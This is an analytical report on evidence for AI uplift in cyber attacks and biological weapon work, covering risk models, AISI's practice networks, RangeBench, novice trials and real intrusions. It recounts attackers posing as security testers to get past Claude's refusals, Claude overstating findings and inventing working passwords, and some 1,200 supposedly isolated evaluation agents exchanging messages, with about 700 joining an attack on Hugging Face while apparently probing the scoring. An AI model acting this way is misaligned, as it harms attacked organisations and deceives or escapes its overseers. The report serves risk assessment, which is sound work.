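The method was supposed to produce a "cost differential score" for each model. To calculate one, the researchers would need to know how much time or expertise the model saves in each phase, and a solved challenge is only indirect evidence of that. They present potential savings as a heatmap of attack types and phases. The heatmap can help a defender decide where to look first, but a 30 percent solve rate doesn't show whether AI cuts the time or expertise needed for weaponization by 10 percent or 90 percent.

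### SaferAI's six steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI. Its method has six steps, which are easiest to follow through one example, a skilled criminal group that attacks small firms with ransomware.

The researchers first chose the scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable state services. Besides the ransomware attack on small firms, the scenarios are phishing by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of access to other criminals, flooding websites with traffic, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure, and state espionage. They left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible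 difference.

In the second step, they split each scenario into four *risk factors*: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They split the chance of success further, using the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. They decided against attack trees because a tree has to describe a particular network, and they thought no single network could represent the rest. A tactic stays in the model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They sometimes set Reconnaissance and Resource Development to 100 percent, reasoning that a group that fails at these never launches an attack, so the number of attempts already accounts for the failure.

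The third step is to estimate the *baseline*, or what happens without useful AI. For the ransomware example, they estimated 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success, for a total of about $102 million a year. To check this against criminals' earnings, they calculated that each member of a ten-person group would make roughly $150,000 a year after costs, which seemed plausible.

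Fourth, they looked for *indicators* of what an AI can do. They examined two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 tasks built on real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team linked each uncertain factor in the ransomware model to one of the two. The researchers admit that some links are weak. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so they used Cybench for it because the cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the files.

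In the fifth step, an expert sees a benchmark task and estimates a factor, such as the chance of getting into the network, for attackers whose AI can solve that task and every easier one. Nine cybersecurity specialists did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, so the team used human experts to make the estimates only for that scenario. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five specialists, and one human expert checked the resulting uplift figures for implausible values.

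The last step is a *simulation*. The computer picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Using one expert's ranges for each run matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the rest.

### What the nine models showed

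The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in phishing by amateurs. The team had already removed scenarios in which it expected little uplift, so increases in most of the rest are less surprising. Comparisons between scenarios are more informative, but they showed no simple pattern. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four risk factors explained most of the increase.

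The expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the drop probably comes from the way they expressed uncertainty. The model calculates an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Murray and colleagues noticed that simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the average even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for a ransom runs from $50,000 to $1 million, with $100,000 most likely and an average of about $242,000. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely ransom to $120,000, but gives a range of $80,000 to $160,000. The average falls to $120,000, so the attack looks half as damaging although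 the expert thought AI would help the attacker.

AI helped most with the ATT&CK tactics Execution (running malicious code), Impact (here, mostly locking the files) and Initial Access. In the more detailed results, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation were also among the tactics it helped most. The ranking varied a lot, and in some scenarios the chance of Initial Access fell.

The design of the model also affects this ranking. A tactic fixed at 100 percent can't rise, and the team did not ask for new estimates where the baseline was already at least 85 percent. In the ransomware model, Reconnaissance and Resource Development stay at 100 percent however good the AI becomes. DeepMind's specialists found that reconnaissance and weaponization, which cover much of the same work, were the most expensive phases. AI could therefore save a gang weeks of preparation without changing either tactic's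 percentage. The saving could appear only indirectly, as more attempts or better results at a later tactic.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and they agreed fairly well on probabilities. The simulated figures were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never off by more than 15 percent. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Because the model multiplies the factors, the increase in total damage calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones.

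This makes the seven-out-of-nine result uncertain. If the simulated experts are also too cautious in the other scenarios, the real uplift is larger than the models estimate. The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either, because there is no record of how an attacker's success changes when AI solves a harder benchmark task. One human expert gave the same answer for every task, and another gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently without considering it.

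The indicators are also becoming outdated. In October 2025, Murray and colleagues took current AI to solve about 55 percent of Cybench and treated a perfect score as a future scenario. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93 percent of it.

### Planning belongs to no stage

Murray and colleagues list many gaps in their method. They don't model how defenders respond, they assume attackers can get past an AI's safeguards, and they treat each tactic as either a success or a failure. In a real attack, an intruder may succeed at one tactic but leave traces that cause trouble later.

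Planning is the most important gap for the question of short and sustained help. AI may help an attacker choose a strategy or decide what to do next, and no single tactic covers this work. Murray and colleagues suggest that this help could raise the number of people able to attempt an attack, or the number of attempts they can complete. They also note that some BountyBench tasks require planning, so the estimates may already include a little of the effect.

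Suppose the ransom gang's first delivery fails and the gang is ready to give up. Its members describe what happened to an AI, which advises them to wait a week and approach a different department. Their next letter is no better than the first, so a test of the AI's letter-writing would show no uplift. But if the second try has the same 0.4 chance as the first and the two are independent, the AI's advice to try again raises the gang's chance of delivery from 0.4 to 0.64, and its chance of completing the whole attack from 0.01 to 0.016.

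An expert could include this in an estimate for delivery, but only if they thought of it. Murray and colleagues ask for one probability that covers every use of a tactic in an attack. They recognise that this is a lot to keep in mind, since an intruder may move between machines many times and get better at it.

DeepMind's method has a similar difficulty. Its network simulations require planning, but the researchers report the results under skills such as reconnaissance and exploitation. The cost estimate for each phase also leaves out the work of deciding when to move between phases, unless the experts included it. Both methods are therefore better at describing help from a finished piece of work, such as a program, than help from an adviser or agent that follows the attack from beginning to end.

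Modelling the sale of access to other criminals raises a related problem. The seller's part ends once the stolen passwords are on the market, but most of the harm comes later, when someone else uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the seller in detail and made rough assumptions about the buyer. They suggest linking models of the two groups, which would require an estimate of how well the handoff works.

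### 0.084 or 0.60?

Anterola and colleagues multiplied SaferAI's figures (which they cite under the name of another co-author, Barrett) and estimated a 0.084 probability that a skilled criminal group takes over a company's network. They compared this with a result from the AI Security Institute's practice network, where Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, or 0.60. They call the two numbers estimates of the same quantity, note that they differ about sevenfold, and don't resolve the difference.

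Fairly modest disagreements about the stages could produce a sevenfold gap in the overall chance. With seven stages, an average chance of 0.70 at each gives an overall chance of about 0.08, and an average of 0.93 gives 0.60.

Anterola and colleagues appear to have got the smaller number, 0.084, by multiplying SaferAI's baseline values, the chances of success at each stage without AI. Their figures for lateral movement, collection and impact are identical to those in SaferAI's baseline model. The total is also consistent with SaferAI's overall chance of success without AI, 0.064, because SaferAI's model includes two stages that Anterola and colleagues left out, Discovery and Command and Control. If each had a chance of about 0.87, the total would fall from 0.084 to 0.064. The comparison is therefore mostly between human criminals without AI and an AI agent, so the results should differ.

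SaferAI's simulated experts also estimated the stage probabilities with AI help for the attacker, so we can repeat the multiplication. The table uses their most likely values. Collection and exfiltration keep their baseline probabilities, which were already so high that the team didn't ask for new estimates.

| Stage | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
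|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Collection | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Impact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Product, before rounding | 0.084 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

These products are rough, and Murray and colleagues warn against combining most likely values directly. But if they are roughly right, adding AI at most doubles the 0.084, so something else must explain the rest.

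One possible explanation is that SaferAI's figures describe ransomware, while the practice attack aims to take control of a network. Anterola and colleagues tested this by varying the two stages that matter most on the practice network, lateral movement and exfiltration, but the product only ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. The testers also gave the model network access, so it didn't have to find its own way in. Removing initial access from the last column raises the product from 0.17 to about 0.23.

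Another possible explanation is that the estimates ignore differences in skill. Ignoring them made the product far too small in the example of beginners and professionals. Skill differences probably explain less here than elsewhere, because the borrowed figures already describe a single class of skilled groups. SaferAI also asked its experts to assume that the previous tactic had succeeded, though people may not follow that instruction well.

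The lack of defenders seems the most promising explanation for what remains. In the April runs nobody was defending the practice network, so a failed step wasted computing time but had few other consequences. If attackers got a second, independent try at every stage in the first column, the product would rise from 0.084 to about 0.47, without any AI. In a real company, a failed try may alert somebody. SaferAI's figures allow for some of this. Its estimate for lateral movement, for example, accounts for small firms with good backups that the intruder can't reach. The practice network's designers also built a route through it, whereas a criminal may spend weeks on a company that has no usable weakness.

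Chance could also account for some of the gap. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.26 to 0.88, and the low end is close to the 0.23 that remains after the two corrections.

The mismatch doesn't affect the harm totals that Anterola and colleagues publish, because they use 0.60 there, but the choice of baseline does. Their calculation assumes that criminals without AI already succeed in half of such attacks, a figure they set so that all their categories add up to an estimate of global cybercrime. An AI that succeeds 60 percent of the time raises the success rate by a fifth if the baseline is 0.50, but to about seven times the baseline if it is 0.084. An analyst could defend either baseline for some group of attackers and targets, but not both for the same group.

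Comparing results stage by stage would be more useful. An analyst could use the practice network's logs to count how many runs reached lateral movement, work out what share of those got past it, and compare that share with the experts' 0.71. Repeating the runs with defenders on the network would then show how much of the difference comes from retrying without consequence. Ten runs are too few for either step, since only a handful may reach the later stages.

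## How far along a cyber attack do AI agents get?

A few tests now record where each run stopped, which makes a stage-by-stage comparison possible. The longest series comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses a 32-step attack on a practice network called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of separate expert-level challenges in April 2026 but finished this attack in only 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

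In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the agent starts with a connection to a network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. It has to steal passwords, move between machines, take apart an unfamiliar program to see how it works, and copy data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model can't take in that much at once, so the software around it summarizes the older part of the record as the run goes on. If a password drops out of the summary, the agent has to find it again.

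### Why 73 percent doesn't predict 3 in 10

Most of the 32 steps must be much easier than the expert-level challenges, or the agent must get many tries at them, and probably both are true. If each step were as hard as an expert-level challenge and the agent had one try at each, it would finish about once in 24,000 runs, but it finished three times in ten. There were no defenders on the network, so a failed attempt only used up tokens.

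If all 32 steps of the attack were equally hard, an agent that finishes 30 percent of the time would have a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step, and one that finishes 60 percent of the time would have a 98.4 percent chance. An agent with a 90 percent chance at each step would finish about 3 percent of the time, and one with a 99 percent chance would finish 72 percent of the time. The steps aren't equally hard, but the calculation shows that a model that rarely completes a whole attack may be only a little less reliable at each step than one that usually does.

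AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs in May and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck at an earlier stage, in the part of the network that contains ordinary computers, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would attack the industrial equipment.

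GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took the model's results as a sign that recent gains are not limited to one family of models. With only ten runs, luck could explain the difference between 3 and 6 completions, but it is less likely to explain repeated gains across several models and networks.

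How long a task would take a human doesn't explain where these models fail. AISI also has self-contained tasks, six of which would take a human expert at least eight hours by its estimate. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds for a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. A task that would take a specialist a whole day can therefore be quick for an AI if everything it needs is in one place. The Last Ones would take a specialist about 20 hours, which isn't enormously longer, but the work is spread over many machines, and the agent has to work out along the way which results it will need later.

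AISI's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggest that getting through an attack chain is partly a separate ability from doing single tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on single tasks, but on the practice networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which is three months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't at the frontier in cyber skills even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

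AISI also cannot say why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. It may have lacked a skill that the next step required, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. An evaluator could tell which by giving a fresh agent all the earlier results and starting it where the first one stalled. If the fresh agent also failed, a missing skill would probably be the cause.

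A full-length run costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a gang could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if failures are due to chance, but if the model can't do one of the steps, none of the 70 will get past it.

### Three machines in one hour

Specialists build AISI's networks by hand, which is why there are so few. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates the job. The system takes practice copies of real, publicly known weaknesses and links them in chains of three inside simulated company networks. An AI agent that has instructions for each weakness then attempts the whole attack, and the system keeps only the networks where the agent succeeds. The resulting test, RangeBench, places each of 287 different chains in four sizes of network,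 for a total of 1,148 networks.

In every network the agent must compromise a machine at the edge, use it to reach a second machine, and use the second to reach a third. Each machine holds a hidden objective, so the log records how far the agent got. The agent gets 300 turns and one hour. In the main version of the test it also gets a map of the network, the names of the weaknesses and any passwords it needs, but no instructions for exploiting the weaknesses.

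| Model | Runs that reached the first objective | Runs that reached all three | Share of runs past the first that finished | Average chance at each later machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 0.87 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 0.73 |

Between 24.5 and 47.0 percent of the runs that got through the first machine failed later, which Jiang and colleagues call a "sustained-compromise gap". Some later failures are expected because the runs had two more chances to fail, so the question is whether the agents failed more often than we would predict by multiplying the success rates for each stage.

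Kimi-K3, the best of the four models, showed no sign of getting worse at later machines. It passed the first machine in 73.8 percent of runs, the second in 64.2 percent and the third in 55.7 percent. Among runs that had passed the previous machine, its success rate was therefore 87 percent at both the second (64.2 / 73.8) and the third (55.7 / 64.2), so the first machine was the hardest for it. The other three models also did better on average at the later machines than at the first, as shown in the last column of the table, which is the square root of the column before it.

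That still doesn't show that sustaining an attack is easy. Runs that fail at the first machine never reach the second, so those that do reach it come disproportionately from chains that suit the model, much as the professionals outlasted the beginners in the earlier example. This raises the later success rates and could hide a real decline. To detect a decline, the researchers would have to compare an agent that reaches the second machine by itself with a fresh agent that starts there.

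Some agents may also have failed at the third machine because they reached the one-hour limit. Kimi-K3's median run took 44.6 minutes, and 56.7 minutes on the largest networks, which had about 50 visible machines. GLM-5.2's median on those networks was the full 60 minutes. Refusals count as failures too, so a low score may partly reflect a model's safety training. The four models in the table don't include Mythos Preview or any other model that had finished an AISI network.

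The information an agent starts with affects its success much more than depth does. With only the address of the entry machine and the objective, Kimi-K3 finished 15.4 percent of runs. A map of the network raised that to 20.1 percent, and adding the weaknesses and passwords raised it to 55.7 percent. Jiang and colleagues warn that the model may remember some of these public weaknesses from its training, so the gain may not come only from having less to search for. Even so, a test that provides each machine's weaknesses leaves out a good part of the attack.

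### Weaknesses that don't connect

While the researchers were building the test, their agents exploited 239 of 257 weaknesses separately. When the system combined three of these weaknesses at random, the complete attack worked in only 4.0 percent of cases, although the machines ran properly in 88.5 percent.

The problems arose mostly in moving from one attack to the next. An attack that only lets the intruder read files is no use if the next one requires the ability to run commands. Even with the right type of access, the first machine may lack a tool the second attack needs, or the network may block a connection it needs. Matching each attack's result to the next one's requirements raised the share that worked to 43.5 percent. Also checking the known practical requirements raised it to 60.0 percent.

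An AI agent judged whether each chain worked, so some of the rejected chains probably do work. When a stronger agent retried 150 chains that the system had rejected during construction, it completed 12. The low figure for random combinations also doesn't apply to a real intruder, who chooses among the weaknesses that a company happens to have. But it does show why an analyst shouldn't take three successes on separate challenges to mean that a three-stage attack is likely. Even if an agent can exploit each of three weaknesses, there may be no route through all three.

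The same experiments provide a rare measurement of how often failed attacks can be rescued. In 77 cases, the agent failed to carry out an attack that looked feasible. With 100 more turns, it succeeded in 14 of them. With a similar budget and another AI agent's diagnosis of what had gone wrong, it succeeded in 31. The ransom gang's adviser helped in a similar way by getting the gang to try a second delivery.

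### A network with no planted way in

The designers of these networks made sure that a route existed, but AISI didn't plant one in a newer test called Zero Energy. With help from the security firm SpecterOps, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

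GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardened cyber range in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure problem (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

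Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 0.74, so they don't prove that success is nearly certain. The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding is less strange than it looks, because small gains at each step greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain. AISI also saw the agents work in new ways. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and repaired their own tools. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that agents lost track of their progress and couldn't recover from simple errors, which would keep them from sustaining an investigation for 15 or 40 hours.

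People still gave the agents the objective and a connection to the network, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI had meant the agents to break into some outward-facing machines first, but an error in the network's setup let them reach protected internal services directly, though without passwords. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", so even this test skipped much of the first stage.

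Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody monitored or responded to its alarms. The testers had also turned off one of Windows's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Real companies mostly use cloud services, which the simulation left out. Their staff also make mistakes and leave old systems in place, which would often make an intruder's job easier.

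AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or a human guide could improve them (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). The two statements are compatible, because AISI is describing the models' skill and Haigh the defences they would face. Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

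Ordinary users don't get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. Such controls don't work on a model that people can run on their own machines. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models with similar cyber abilities to appear during 2027.

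### What the agents do for a novice

AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a person. RAND, an American research organisation, had run such a trial with 2025 chatbots and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants had up to eight hours, and even those with some technical background almost never solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges in April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. Using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers had no real knowledge of hacking, wrote simple prompts and stepped in only when a process froze.

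The title slightly overstates what the experiment showed, because the researchers typed the prompts and no novices took part in the second round. Beginners might have trouble installing the agent, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, or might not notice a frozen process. The models had also improved between the two rounds, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from switching from a chatbot to an agent. But the switch probably helped a great deal, because the agent ran the commands and reported the results itself. With a chatbot, the participant had to do both accurately, and beginners are likely to be worst at those parts of consultation.

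Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress that a different model had left on the target system, though nobody had arranged the handoff. This suggests that a company that only partly cleans up after one intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

RAND's challenges are still separate puzzles, without defenders. *CyScenarioBench* is meant to be closer to a whole campaign. It comes from Irregular, the security company that wrote the 50 challenges in the Google DeepMind study under its earlier name, Pattern Labs. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents. It works out what the attackers decided and what constrained them, turns that into an attack tree, and builds an unfamiliar network around it. Some scenarios include simulated employees who may fall for a deception, and monitoring tools that react to the intruder.

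The company Irregular tests models at three levels: a single skill, a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. It also records how a run fails, for example when the agent pursues a dead end or acts on outdated information about the network. It says models commonly do well at individual tasks such as writing code but fail at putting the tasks in order or fixing their own mistakes.

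Tests of single tasks could underestimate or overestimate the danger, depending on whether a model is better or worse at connecting tasks than its separate scores suggest. Irregular concludes that they underestimate it, but its own example suggests the opposite, because a model that can do the tasks but can't connect them will look more capable in the tests than it would be in an attack. The company keeps its scenarios private so that models can't have memorised them, which also prevents outsiders from judging how realistic they are.

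### Two intrusions outside the test networks

Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign remains one of the few detailed accounts of people running a long attack through an AI agent. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. To get past the model's refusals, they posed as employees of a security firm doing legitimate tests.

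The operators chose the targets and built the system that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. Claude then did most of the searching, testing and sorting of stolen data, which is where the figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from. Anthropic estimated that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, allowed Claude to use stolen passwords to move further into the network, and decided which data to take.

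People made most of these decisions at the handoffs between stages, and Anthropic's account suggests why. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. If nobody checks such a result, the next stage starts from false information. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

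Security researchers who doubted the account pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Without them, nobody outside the company could confirm what had happened. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does. Others compared Claude's role to that of existing hacking toolkits, which save time without giving users new kinds of abilities. These objections weaken the 80 to 90 percent figure most, since it depends on how Anthropic counted the work. The later AISI results make long autonomous runs more plausible, but they concern newer models and don't confirm what Claude did in 2025.

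METR investigated the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI cyber evaluation. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, GPT-6 Astra was not involved. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. The agents passed results among themselves, so the attack didn't depend on one agent remembering everything. The intrusion is evidence from a real system, but it began in an evaluation that had given the agents an offensive task, which is an unusual starting point.

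### What one short episode now completes

AI agents can now complete several parts of a cyber attack, each in a single episode of work. Writing the deceptive letter was always an easy case. Judging by RAND's results, agents can also break into one reachable machine with a known weakness, because they can try an attack, see at once whether it worked and try again. This gives the person working access, which they can use as they could a finished letter.

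AI agents are also getting better at finding previously unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several in widely used software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. A flaw that an agent finds in one run can be given to someone who couldn't find one themselves, although that person may still waste it, as the criminal group that Google described in May shows.

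Reconnaissance includes gathering background on a company from public sources, which an agent can do in one request, and learning what is inside the company's network, which takes more steps because the agent has to look, act on what it sees and look again. RangeBench gives a rough measure of how hard this second task is. Kimi-K3's success rate rose from 20.1 to 55.7 percent when it was given the weaknesses and passwords.

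Moving through a network and gaining control of it still take sustained effort, but during 2026 AI agents became able to supply much of that effort themselves. In the provisional table, exploring a network required either an AI that keeps track of the attack's state or a skilled intruder who consults an AI. Zero Energy supports the first option for a network that nobody is monitoring. To the person who starts the run, 15 hours of autonomous work can look much like a bounded contribution, because they make one request in the evening and get a result the next day. But the gang loses only a few minutes if the AI gets a letter wrong, whereas a defender who notices the agent in its ninth hour can undo everything it has gained.

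The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has yet published a test in which an agent like GPT-6.2 Astra has to outlast a competent security team that is trying to remove it. The tests also stop when the agent has the data or control of the network, so they don't cover collecting a ransom or laundering the money. Getting into the network from outside is also poorly measured. AISI plans to run its next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, and the difference in success rates would show how much getting in still holds an agent back.

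## Which biological stages has AI been shown to help with?

Researchers cannot test a whole biological attack the way they can run a whole cyber attack on a practice network, so they test parts of one, using exam questions, written plans, design work on a computer and laboratory exercises with harmless material. AI clearly helps beginners with the questions and the computer work, and it probably helps people write better plans. The only large laboratory trial found no significant gain from AI, though the models it used are now more than a year old.

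### Two planning trials from 2024

OpenAI's 2024 study covered five stages, from ideation to release. It had 100 participants, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some university biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Assessors marked the written answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed real gains of this size.

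The experts seem to have gained more than the students, although Ackerman and colleagues expect unskilled people to gain most. The figures are too uncertain to show who gains more.

RAND's exercise of the same year asked teams to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Judges rated how workable the plans were. Teams using one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams using the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the results partly reflect those safeguards.

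Both trials used early models and asked only for written work. By 2025, models had become much better at answering questions that come up during laboratory work.

### Questions that experts find hard

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original 2025 study outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

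The experts scored low. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, gives a human score of 21.1 percent on the questions that don't need images. The marking may explain much of this, because each question lists several statements and an answer is right only if it picks out exactly the true ones. If a question has five statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 73 percent of the time would get the whole question right about 21 percent of the time, while a model that judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time would score about 44 percent. A model can therefore double the experts' score without knowing twice as much, because small advantages multiply across statements as they do across the stages of an attack.

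The test also supplies a clear written description of the problem. In a laboratory, somebody has to notice the problem and describe it first.

### Beginners with AI at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, such as English or philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long task with or without AI. Across eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

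Experts using the internet but no AI were scored on four of the problem sets, and beginners with AI outscored them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question on the short-answer sets, so their scores may understate what they could do with more time.

The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them. Some participants must have ignored or overruled good answers, or asked the wrong questions. A user can therefore fail to get the full benefit of an AI even when the work involves no laboratory. Safeguards hindered few participants, since 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

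Participants in the study knew whether they had AI, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. On one long task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, which probably reduced the advantage of having AI. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large effect, but the study showed an effect only on answers to set problems.

### Anthropic's 2.53 and its threshold

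In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. "Acquiring" here covers the whole route to possessing one, not just the acquisition stage. People with the model scored about 63 percent on average and people with only the internet about 25 percent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out the danger and released the model under stricter safeguards.

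Caution was reasonable, but the upper threshold makes little sense for this trial. If people without AI score 25 percent, a perfect score with AI is only 4 times as high, so no model could reach the threshold of 5 times. The maximum possible gain shrinks as the comparison group's score rises, even if the plans become more dangerous.

The ratio also compares scores on plans, whereas multiplying the stages together requires the probability that a plan works. A plan that covers 63 percent of what it should may still fail if the missing part is essential. In an earlier trial of this kind, Anthropic found that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Such trials are also small. Zhang and colleagues mention samples of 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually good participants could change the ratio a lot.

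### Agents that do the computer work themselves

A beginner may not need to understand a design task if an AI agent can do it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks that combine biology with software, and finds that leading models match or exceed human experts. A model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. The scores exclude refusals, so they measure what the models can do when they don't refuse.

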